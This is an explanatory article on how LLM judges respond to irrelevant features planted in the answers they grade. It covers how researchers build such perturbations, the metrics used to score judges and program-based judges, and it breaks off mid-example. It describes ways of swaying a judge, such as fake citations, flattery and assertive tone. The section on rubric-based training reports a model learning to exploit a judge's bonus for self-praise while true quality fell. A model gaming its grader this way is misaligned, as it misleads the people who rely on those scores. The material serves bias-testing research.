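# How well LLM judges resist biases planted in the answers they grade

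## What an LLM judge is and what it means to plant a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually another model's answer to a question. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check the answer against a key, as with essays, advice or open conversation, and when paying people to read everything would be slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early argument for relying on them. It found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other.

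Agreement on average does not rule out preferences unrelated to quality, such as a preference for long answers or footnotes. To find these preferences, researchers plant a bias by adding an irrelevant feature to an answer or its surroundings, then check whether the verdict changes. The judgment before the addition is called the clean trial, and the judgment after it is called the perturbed trial.

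### What a judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's question and one or two answers. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers. The standard pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks for an impartial comparison of helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, then a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single answer, here from 1 to 10.

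When the judge compares answers in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring each answer on its own can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. In either mode, the developer can give the judge a reference solution to compare against.

Researchers disagree about whether a judge is easier to sway when it compares two answers (pairwise) or scores one alone (pointwise). Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran most of their tests pairwise, reasoning that context easily influences a lone score when the judge has no reference answer. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models and found pairwise judging easier to sway. When they added a distracting feature to the answer the judge had liked less, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35%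 of cases and pointwise ones in 9%. They argue that seeing answers side by side amplifies small differences in tone or style.

All these judges write their verdict in words, whereas a reward model reads a question with an answer and outputs a single score, without reasons. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have ranked, until it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call judges that write "generative" and reward models "discriminative", and their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests both. To compare two answers with a reward model, one scores each separately and then compares the scores. The model's input doesn't include the order of the answers or any remark between them, so cues planted in those places cannot affect its scores.

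### One pair of answers, dressed in different ways

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their catalogue of twelve biases with a pair of answers that take no expertise to judge. One correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other states the reverse. A judge should choose the true answer whatever else the two contain. The table gives slightly shortened versions of their examples of cues inside an answer.

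| Planted feature | Name of the bias | The answer that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | Reference bias, or authority bias | "According to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4), 0.11 is greater" |
| Rich formatting | Rich-content bias, or beauty bias | A bold "Analysis Summary" label, then **0.11 > 0.9** in bold |
| Padding | Verbosity bias, or length bias | "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" |
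| Confident tone | Assertiveness bias | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" |
| Emotional tone | Sentiment bias | "It is wonderful and exciting that 0.11 is greater than 0.9!" |
| Agreement with the user | Sycophancy bias | "You are absolutely correct", to a user who believes 0.11 is larger |
| Spurious detail | Concreteness bias | "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90" |
| Identity cue | Gender or race bias | "I am a woman. 0.9 > 0.11" |

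Every feature in the table except the identity cue goes on the false answer to make it more attractive. The identity cue goes on the correct answer, and the judge shows the bias by marking that answer down.

A second group of cues changes what surrounds the two answers but not their wording. The simplest test, for position bias, shows the false answer first instead of second. To test for bandwagon bias, researchers tell the judge that 90% of people believe the false answer is better. Zhou and colleagues also place the true answer first and insert "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two, so that the false answer reads like a considered correction. Ye and colleagues, whose testing framework CALM covers a different set of twelve biases, reveal which model supposedly wrote each answer or mention that one of the assistants loves eating pasta.

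The same bias can be planted in an answer or in its surroundings. For identity, Zhou and colleagues put the cue in the answer's own voice, while Ye and colleagues leave the answers alone and add a sentence to the judge's prompt giving one assistant's "true identity", such as a refugee. The difference matters in practice because whoever runs the judge controls the surroundings and can shuffle the order or remove names, but the model under evaluation controls what is in the answer, including any citations or confident tone.

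### Bias and error

A judge that picks the false answer is wrong, but the wrong verdict alone does not show bias. It may simply be bad at decimals. Zhou and colleagues separate the two possibilities formally. Let Q₁ and Q₂ stand for how well each answer does the task. For a pair, an ideal verdict depends on these and nothing else:

verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂)

Real answers also have attributes irrelevant to the task, Z₁ and Z₂, such as tone, length and layout, and the judgment takes place in a context C, which includes the order of the answers and any remarks around them. The actual verdict may depend on all of it:

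verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C)

Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes and both Qs stay fixed. An error is a misreading of Q itself because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. In their example of an error, a judge compares two answers about the square root of 36. One gives 6, and the other gives 7, claiming that 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers the second has missed the false multiplication, which explains the failure without any decoration in the answer.

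Earlier work defined bias differently. Ye and colleagues include "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice broken reasoning, among their twelve biases, and treat any difference between the clean and perturbed verdicts as a sign of bias. Zhou and colleagues object that such labels confuse a judge's lack of ability with a preference, so they count a flipped verdict only if the judge got the clean trial right.

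The two failures plausibly need different repairs, too. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten math questions, showing it the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt cut the failures to 3 of 20. A reference solution supplies knowledge the judge lacked or failed to use. It gives no obvious protection against a bias toward headings in essays, where there is no solution to supply.

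Whoever builds the test must still decide which attributes belong to Z in the formal definition, which can be hard. A fake citation clearly belongs. Headings are less clear, since they can help a reader find the step they need, and for some tasks good layout is part of doing the task well.

### How researchers make the edit

The early "repetitive list" test of Zheng and colleagues shows the basic method. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information. They inserted the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. The judge compared the padded answer with the original, and failed if it preferred the padded one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

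One question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded list defined transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 praised the padded answer as more comprehensive, while GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy. As a check, the researchers gave the judges two identical answers, and all of them correctly called a tie. The sample is tiny and the models are long out of date. GPT-4 also wrote the padding, which may have made it easier for GPT-4 to spot. Still, the test has the essential parts of later ones: a known addition, a comparison that isolates it, and a control.

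Later studies have a model rewrite the answers and cover many features at once. Ye and colleagues require that the edit not change whether the answer is correct and that it keep the meaning as close as possible to the original, because otherwise a changed verdict might be justified. The edit must also be substantial enough to notice, because a trivial edit would not change the verdict and would make any judge look robust.

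They tell the rewriting model to pad an answer with sentences that are on topic but redundant. To cite a fake book, the model fills in a template with an invented author, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title built from the answer's keywords, and a page number. Other templates produce a web address or a remark attributed to a famous politician or scientist. To add emotion, the model rewrites the answer as cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its length and conclusion. Tripathi and colleagues also forbid the model from correcting mistakes, since a helpful model might otherwise repair a bad answer while changing its tone.

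Edits that share a name can differ a good deal, so the three studies' results on "verbosity" are not directly comparable. The repetitive list repeats content, and the padding prompt of Ye and colleagues adds redundant sentences. In their "prolixity" prompt, Tripathi and colleagues ask for dense, academic language with technical vocabulary, which is closer to a test of whether judges favor jargon.

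Zhou and colleagues edited both answers in pairs that people had already ranked. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove the feature from the preferred answer and add it to the other, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the edited pairs, and they kept only those where its choice still matched the original human preference. They sampled 500 pairs for each type of bias and, for the features that required rewriting, kept between 291 and 397.

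The check catches real failures. In one discarded case, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. The formatting edit turned the worse answer into a structured, informative guide to arguing well, and the checking model rated it more useful than the supposedly better answer. Two human annotators later examined 100 of the surviving pairs. They found the intended feature in 95% of them, and the better answer was still better in 97%. Formatting again had the lowest rate of preserved order, at 14 of 16 pairs.

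The checking model is itself an LLM judge, so it cannot distinguish a pair that fooled it from a pair whose quality order really changed, and the check removes both. At least one strong judge therefore resisted the bias in every remaining pair, and the benchmark may understate how often the original edits would mislead a judge of similar strength.

### Why a biased judge matters

The most direct harm is to rankings. Tripathi and colleagues used LLM judges to rank six models by their answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. They computed Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, as in chess. Then they had the answers of the three lowest-ranked models rewritten in a more assertive tone and judged everything again. Under pairwise judging, the weak models rose sharply, so a developer could improve a model's ranking by changing only its style. The shifts were smaller under pointwise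 judging.

Training raises the stakes, because a judge's score can serve as the reward that a model learns to maximise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. True quality can't be observed in an ordinary training run, so they planted a bias in the judge instead of in the answers. One judge scored answers without the planted bias, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words.

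They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, under eight combinations of feature and dataset. In six of them, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or dropped. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the feature. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The bonus is artificial, so the experiment shows how a biased reward can harm a model, but not how often a judge's native biases do comparable damage.

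The kind of mistake a judge makes also affects what a model learns from it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when the judge had a preference about form, rewarding long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in 8 of 8 runs.

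Yue and Vance also found that a mistake about content can spread to new questions, as a bias can. A strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When asked new questions about such capitals, one of the trained models then refused to name 98% of those it had known before training. Yue and Vance explain both results by saying that a model can carry over whatever it can recognise in the question or in the shape of its own answer, and that a planted feature such as length is recognisable everywhere.

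## How resistance to planted biases is measured

Researchers use the verdicts from the clean and perturbed trials to calculate percentages that measure different things, so the same judge can look resistant on one and badly biased on another. Some papers also use the same name for different calculations.

### The basic scores

Call the two answers A and B, and suppose a researcher plants the bias in B. Over N pairs, the two simplest scores are:

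flip rate = (pairs whose verdict differs between the two trials) / N

biased-response win rate = (pairs in which the judge picks B in the perturbed trial) / N

The flip rate compares the two trials, while the win rate uses only the second. If a judge picked B before the edit and still picks it afterwards, that pair adds to the win rate even though the edit did not change the judge's choice.

Ye and colleagues report the complement of the flip rate, which they call the robustness rate (RR). Write yᵢ for the clean verdict on pair i, ŷᵢ for the perturbed verdict, and 1[…] for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

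RR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ] = 1 − flip rate

They also send each clean pair to the judge a second time. From the second verdict, y′ᵢ, they calculate a consistency rate (CR), which shows how often the judge agrees with itself when nothing has changed:

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = y′ᵢ]

Other papers use these names for different measures. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) uses "consistency" for stability after a bias is planted, which is closer to Ye and colleagues' robustness rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) plants no bias and uses "flip rate" for the share of repeated verdicts on the same pair that differ from the majority verdict. This flip rate is not the complement of CR, because if 14% of runs go against the majority, two runs chosen at random disagree about 24% of the time.

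A low flip rate is good only if the verdict should stay the same. One of CALM's tests breaks the reasoning in the better answer, which makes the other answer the better one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore count an unchanged verdict as a failure in that test.

### What the published definitions leave open

Two papers on PAJAMA, a system that judges answers with short programs written by a language model, report the biased-response win rate. In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues say it measures "how frequently biases affect preferences". Read literally, that means how often a bias changes the verdict, but the name describes how often the biased answer wins, which can happen even when the bias has no effect. They also credit PAJAMA with "consistent, correct responses", which leaves it unclear whether a stable but wrong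 verdict counts as consistent.

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) defines the win rate as "the percentage in which the biased response ultimately wins", and the flip rate as "the percentage of samples whose verdict changes under perturbation". As defined, the flip rate counts flips away from the biased answer as well as flips towards it. But just before these definitions, the paper describes the trials as "measuring whether the perturbation flips the preference toward the biased response", which would exclude flips away from it.

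Neither definition specifies how to count a tie, and the results tables don't include a win rate for the clean trial. The 2026 paper states that lower is better for both scores, and the 2025 paper also treats the lowest win rate as the best.

### One hundred pairs of equally good answers

In a hypothetical example, four judges each compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, A and B. The bias is always planted in B, and there are no ties. Judge 4 always picks the first answer, so its results depend on whether B comes first or second. The net shift is the number of flips towards B minus the number of flips away from it.

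| Judge | Picks B, clean | Picks B, perturbed | Flips towards B | Flips away from B | Flip rate | Win rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 65% | +15 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 15% | 35% | +15 |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 45% | 5% | −45 |
| 4, B always first | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 4, B always second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Judge 2's win rate is 30 points lower than Judge 1's, but that gap existed before anyone edited an answer, and the planted bias moved both rates by 15 points. Counting only flips towards B would lower Judge 1's flip rate from 25% to 20% and leave Judge 2's at 15%.

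The two judges have equal net shifts, but Judge 1 was easier to sway. It initially rejected B in 50 pairs and switched to B in 20 of them, or 40%, after the bias was added. Judge 2 initially rejected B in 80 pairs and switched in 15, or 19%. Calculating these rates requires the clean verdicts as well as the final ones.

Judge 3 is the most distorted of all, yet a ranking by win rate would put it ahead of Judges 1 and 2 because it has the lowest win rate of the first three judges. It chose B as often as A until the researcher added the feature, and then rejected B almost every time. A fake citation could justify those rejections, since a fabricated source is a real defect, but then the two answers are no longer equal in quality and the test no longer measures a bias. This defence also doesn't apply when the feature is a mention of the writer's gender.

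A lower win rate for B is better only while it is above the clean baseline, the share of pairs in which the judge picked B before the edit. Below that baseline, a falling win rate means the judge's choices are becoming more distorted. The win rate of a judge without the bias should equal the baseline, which should be near 50% if the answers are equally good and B appears equally often in each position.

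The baseline can't be recovered from the two published scores. With no ties, they are related as follows, with every quantity a percentage of all pairs:

win rate = clean baseline + flips towards B − flips away from B

flip rate = flips towards B + flips away from B

A judge's win rate and flip rate aren't enough to determine its baseline, because they give two equations with three unknowns. Judge 1's win rate of 65% and flip rate of 25%, for example, fit any baseline from 40% to 90%.

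When the win rate is extreme, though, the equations can still be used to work out a good deal. In their 2025 test with fake citations, Huang and colleagues report a win rate of 2.82% and a consistency of 57.75% for PAJAMA, which implies a flip rate of 42.25%. At most 2.82 points of those flips can have gone towards the cited answer. If there were no ties and both scores cover all pairs, PAJAMA picked the same answers in 39% to 45% of pairs before the citations were added, compared with 2.82% afterwards. PAJAMA therefore looks like a real example of Judge 3, although the paper presents the low win rate as a success. By the same calculation, the win rate for the model Qwen2.5-14B fell from at least 51% to 4.93% when a gender cue was added.

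A baseline of 50% also depends on the two answers in each pair being equally good. In their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues describe the answers in all their bias tests as matched in quality, but they took the verbosity pairs from CALM. Lukassen and colleagues explain that GPT-4-Turbo wrote one answer in each of those pairs to be less clear and coherent than the other, and that CALM pads the weaker one. A good judge should already reject most of the weaker answers in the clean trial, before they are padded, so a low win rate for the padded answers is weak evidence that the judge resists padding.

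One alternative is to use human preferences as the standard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares an answer with a version that has more of some feature, such as jargon. A language model writes the exaggerated version, then rewrites it into a new plain one. Because both answers have been through the same rewriting process, a judge is less likely to be reacting to some other trace of it. The "skew rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the exaggerated version. Ideally, it matches the rate at which people prefer that version.

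That suits features with some real value, such as headings in a long set of instructions. But fake references and rich formatting also sway human judges, as Lukassen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, so an LLM judge that matched people exactly would share their mistakes.

### Judges that choose a position

Judge 4 always picks the first answer, whatever either answer contains, so a planted bias never changes its verdict. B's win rate is 100% if B always comes first and 0% if B always comes second.

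The standard remedy is to show B first in half of the pairs. This stops the order of the answers from inflating or lowering the win rate, but it doesn't reveal position bias. With balanced positions, Judge 4 would have a win rate of 50% and a flip rate of 0%, the same as a perfect judge. To detect the bias, the researcher has to swap the two answers and ask again, which changes Judge 4's verdict in every pair. A test of formatting or citations is therefore hard to interpret without a position test on the same judge.

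OLMo-2-13B, a real model in the 2026 results of Huang and colleagues, is close to Judge 4. It changed its verdict in 93.5% of pairs when they swapped the answers, but in only about 2% when they planted a bias in an answer's content. Yet its win rates ranged from 2% for padding to almost 90% for rich formatting. Because so few verdicts changed, its clean baselines must lie within about two points of those win rates. The planted features therefore had little to do with the win rates, and the positions of the answers are a more likely cause. A reader who saw only the win rates would mistake them for a strong preference for formatting and a strong dislike of padding.

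Always putting the better answer in the same position can inflate a judge's scores. CALM always shows the better answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% for both accuracy and robustness on CALM's content tests. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order for this reason, showing the better answer first in half of the items.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) has a similar problem in its formatting test. The formatted answer always comes first, so a preference for the first position would look like a preference for formatting. In the length test, the longer answer comes first in 34 of 50 pairs. The study measures position preference separately with pairs of identical answers, which gives some idea of how much that preference could be adding to the formatting score.

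The order of the answers also matters for the position test. Zhou and colleagues start with the better answer first, then swap the answers and count how many correct verdicts become wrong. This catches a preference for the first position but misses a preference for the second, because a judge that always picks the second answer would get every clean trial wrong and have no correct verdicts that could change. Running both orders and reporting which position the judge prefers would catch both preferences.

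### Ties and the direction of a flip

The best verdict on two equally good answers is arguably a tie, but many judge prompts don't offer one. When a judge has to pick a winner, even a slight preference counts as a full win. The choices in CALM's pairwise prompt are A and B, and judges rarely answer anything else. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts made with that prompt.

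Allowing ties creates another problem. Suppose a judge changes its verdict from A to a tie in ten of 100 pairs after the bias is planted in B. The flip rate is 10% and the bias has helped B, but B's win rate hasn't changed. A researcher could count a tie as half a win, leave tied pairs out or report them separately, and each choice gives a different result.

Every pair in the controlled dataset of *Judging the Judges* is expected to be judged a tie, so any preference indicates bias, and the sign of the score shows which answer benefits. Lukassen and colleagues leave out a decision model's verdict when it gives both answers a probability of exactly 50%. In the 2025 version of PAJAMA, the formula records a vote for the second answer if a program gives both answers the same score. Huang and colleagues let the programs abstain in the 2026 version.

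When a judge can give a neutral verdict, the direction in which its verdicts change can matter more than how many change. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges 3,822 short texts. Each text answered a question that might invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The judge had to say whether the text supported the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typos, slang or broken punctuation to the texts and asked again.

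Researchers counted flips from "neither" to a person separately from flips in the opposite direction. If noise only made the judges erratic, both kinds should be about equally common, which a binomial test can check. Flips from "neither" to a person outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. The flip rate alone would have shown that the judges were unstable, but not that the noise made texts look more biased to them.

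### Verdicts that change on their own

Some verdicts change even when nobody edits the answers. Ye and colleagues needed the consistency rate to measure this variation because they ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some chance in the model's choice of words.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero and found that verdicts varied between identical runs. The variation ranged from 0.13% for one judge to 5–10% for another, and reached about 40% on close calls. This is a particular problem for tests that use equally good answers, because their comparisons are close calls by design.

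Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair, but most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. The verdict never varied for about 30% of the pairs, while more than a fifth of verdicts went against the majority for another 28%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some of this instability may come from position preference.

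Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote makes a judge's verdicts more consistent. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability on average. Voting doesn't remove a bias, though, and a judge that prefers padded answers in most runs will choose them even more reliably after a vote.

To separate the effect of a planted feature from ordinary variation, Lukassen and colleagues subtract one flip rate from the other. They call the difference the excess:

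excess = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose Judge 1 changes ten verdicts out of 100 when it sees the same clean pairs again. Its CR is 90% and its RR is 75%, so the excess is 15 points. A judge whose RR and CR are both 75% is unreliable, but its excess is zero, so this score shows no sign of bias. The excess can slightly understate a bias, because a random change sometimes cancels a change caused by the planted feature.

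They also test whether an excess could be due to chance. If the feature has no effect, an edited prompt works like another copy of the original, so it shouldn't matter which verdict counts as the plain repeat. They choose that verdict at random 10,000 times and check how often the resulting excess is at least as large as the observed one. Because a real effect can be too small to matter, they call an effect a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points, a threshold they acknowledge is a judgment call.

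Repeating a prompt doesn't control for the change of wording in an edited answer, and any change of wording might alter a verdict. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender edit might not reflect gender bias.

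They recommend comparing each planted feature with a harmless edit that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical models, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The method still detected a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Lukassen and colleagues use a similar control for identity cues. They add a note saying that one answer's author is a software engineer, to measure how much a judge reacts to any note at all.

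Flip rates also miss changes in a judge's confidence that are too small to change the verdict, such as a fall from 95% to 85%. When a judge returns probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues also report the average change in the probability of the answer with the planted feature. The average is positive if the feature helps the answer and negative if it hurts it. For reward models, Zhou and colleagues similarly compare the average score gap between the better and worse answers before and after the edit.

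Researchers who publish a win rate should also report the clean baseline and the number of verdicts that flipped in each direction. They should also state whether they randomized the order of the answers, how they handled ties, and how often verdicts change when the judge is given the same prompt again.

### When one answer really is better

If one answer is known to be better, a changed verdict can be marked right or wrong, which allows more informative scores. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right in the clean trial. After a bias is planted in the worse answers, 12 of those 80 verdicts become wrong, and 6 of the other 20 become right.

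| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias sensitivity rate | 12 / 80 | 15% |
| Flip rate | (12 + 6) / 100 | 18% |
| Robustness rate | 1 − 18 / 100 | 82% |
| Accuracy, clean trial | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Accuracy, biased pairs | (80 − 12 + 6) / 100 | 74% |

Zhou and colleagues introduced the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts that go from right to wrong) / (verdicts right in the clean trial)

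Counting only verdicts that were correct at first helps to separate bias from error, but it leaves out the six wrong verdicts that became right, so sensitivity alone doesn't show how much accuracy the judge lost. In this example, sensitivity is 15%, but accuracy falls by only 6 points.

For the uncertainty in the rate, Zhou and colleagues use a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of verdicts that were right at first, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

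[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.15 and n is 80, which gives an interval from about 9% to 24%. This is well above zero, but it doesn't prove a bias, because a judge that is inconsistent on close pairs might turn ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong ones right. Its sensitivity rate would then be 12.5%, though its accuracy would be unchanged.

McNemar's test addresses this by comparing the two kinds of flip. Let b be the number of verdicts that become wrong and c the number that become right. If the planted feature has no effect on accuracy, the two should be about equal apart from chance. With a small correction for the fact that these are whole numbers, the test statistic is:

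χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For 12 and 6 flips, the statistic is 25/18, or about 1.4. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so 100 pairs aren't enough to show that the feature harmed this judge. The same proportions in 1,000 pairs, with 120 flips against 60, would give about 19 and leave little doubt that it did.

The difference between the two statistics appears in Zhou and colleagues' results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models they tested. Its sensitivity rate is 11.4%, with a narrow interval from 10.2% to 12.7%. But 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right, so accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, and McNemar's test just misses significance. A reward model doesn't choose words at random, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain so many flips in both directions. Incidental changes in wording, which Yang and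 colleagues warn about, are a more plausible cause. However, the test pools all the biases, so a helpful effect of one feature could also partly hide a harmful effect of another.

Accuracy on biased pairs is the easiest of these scores to understand, because it shows how often the judge is right in the test. But it depends on which answers the researchers add the feature to. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, a judge that rewards a feature makes mistakes when the feature is on the worse answer, while one that punishes it makes mistakes when it is on the better answer. If researchers add fake citations only to worse answers, a judge that rejects every answer with a citation gets a perfect score.

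Something like this may have happened with the judges that Zhou and colleagues retrained to resist bias. One of them, based on Qwen2.5-7B, got 72.1% of clean pairs right and 77.4% of biased pairs. A misleading feature shouldn't make a judge more accurate, but most features in this benchmark appear on the worse answer, so a judge that has learned to mark them down would gain from them. One could test this by planting the same features on the better answers, as Lukassen and colleagues do with citations and padding, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

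## Judges written as programs and where bias can enter them

Huang and colleagues take the language model out of the judging step rather than retraining it to ignore misleading features. In PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment), the model writes Python programs, which then score every answer without calling it again.

A judge written as a program scores only the features its code measures. If the code doesn't check for headings or citations, planting them can affect the score only indirectly, for example by making the answer longer. If the code adds points for them, planting them raises the score every time.

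### From a rubric to a vote

In Huang and colleagues' July 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 candidate programs, eight for each of ten rubrics, which include relevance, readability, logical coherence and formatting. Each prompt contains one rubric and ten example pairs with their correct verdicts. Each program must take a question and a single answer and return a number, with higher numbers for better answers. It may use Python's standard text and maths tools but no machine-learning libraries. A text-similarity check discards programs that closely repeat earlier ones.

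Some programs score from 0 to 10 and others from 0 to 100, so PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The extremes set the scale, so one very unusual answer can shrink the differences between all the others. For program j and pair i, let dᵢⱼ be the normalised score of answer 1 minus that of answer 2. The program's vote vᵢⱼ depends on a threshold τⱼ:

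vᵢⱼ = +1 if dᵢⱼ > τⱼ (a vote for answer 1)

vᵢⱼ = −1 if dᵢⱼ < −τⱼ (a vote for answer 2)

vᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise (an abstention)

Huang and colleagues try fifteen thresholds for each program, from 0.00 to 0.14, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set of up to 500 labelled pairs. This accuracy excludes pairs on which the program abstains. They then drop any program that is right less than half the time and keep the most accurate of the rest. The final committee has 8 to 21 programs, depending on the dataset.

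### How the label model weights the votes

A simple majority vote would treat a good program and a poor one alike. Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, describe the extreme case, in which one source is nearly always right and all the others guess. A majority vote then drowns out the only useful source. PAJAMA therefore uses a label model, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each source is and weights its votes accordingly. For k programs that make their errors independently, the standard form is:

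P(v₁, …, vₖ | Y) = (1/Z) exp(Σⱼ θⱼ vⱼ Y)

Here Y is +1 if answer 1 is really better and −1 if answer 2 is, θⱼ is the weight of program j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product vⱼY is +1 for a correct vote, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so a larger θⱼ means program j is more likely to be right. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes the software PAJAMA uses for this step, adds terms for how often each source abstains and for sources that tend to vote alike.

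The formula that Huang and colleagues printed in 2025 has a different exponent, −θᵢ Σᵢ λ̄ᵢY, where λ̄ᵢ is the vote of program i. The weight stands outside the sum, so it isn't tied to any one program's vote, and the minus sign would make correct votes less likely as the weight grows. The sign probably comes from the version of Shin and colleagues, which the 2025 paper cites. They multiply each weight by the distance between the vote and the truth, and a minus sign is right for a distance. For votes of +1 or −1, the distance |v − Y| equals 1 − vY, so

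−θ|v − Y| = −θ + θvY

and the term in vY is positive again. The mistake is probably only in print, since the 2025 system agreed with about 82% of the labels in one dataset.

The label model needs no correct answers to estimate the weights, because reliable programs agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show how to do this with three sources. Let aⱼ be the average of vⱼY, which is 1 for a program that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. If the programs' errors are independent, the average of v₁v₂ equals a₁a₂, and the same holds for the other two combinations. Writing E[…] for an average over all pairs, one can solve for a₁:

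a₁ = √(E[v₁v₂] · E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃])

Suppose that three programs never abstain. Programs 1 and 2 agree on 65% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 60%. Subtracting the disagreement rate from the agreement rate gives averages of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, so a₁ is √(0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20) = 0.6, and program 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. The same calculation gives 75% for program 2 and 70% for program 3. The calculation assumes that the programs are better than guessing on average, because three programs that were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates. Snorkel instead fits its weights by numerical optimisation, also using only the votes.

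### One pair, three programs and a fake citation

Suppose programs with these accuracies judge a pair of answers, A and B, where B contains a numbered list. A tester then adds a fake book title, a year and a page number to B. The scores in the table are already normalised.

| Program | Accuracy | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B, clean | Vote, clean | Score of B, with citation | Vote, with citation |
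|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 | A | 0.65 | A |
| Formatting | 75% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B | 0.60 | B |
| Evidence | 70% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Abstains | 0.50 | B |

If both answers are equally likely to be better at the outset, the label model gives:

P(A is better | votes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 Σⱼ θⱼvⱼ)), with θⱼ = ½ ln(accuracyⱼ / (1 − accuracyⱼ))

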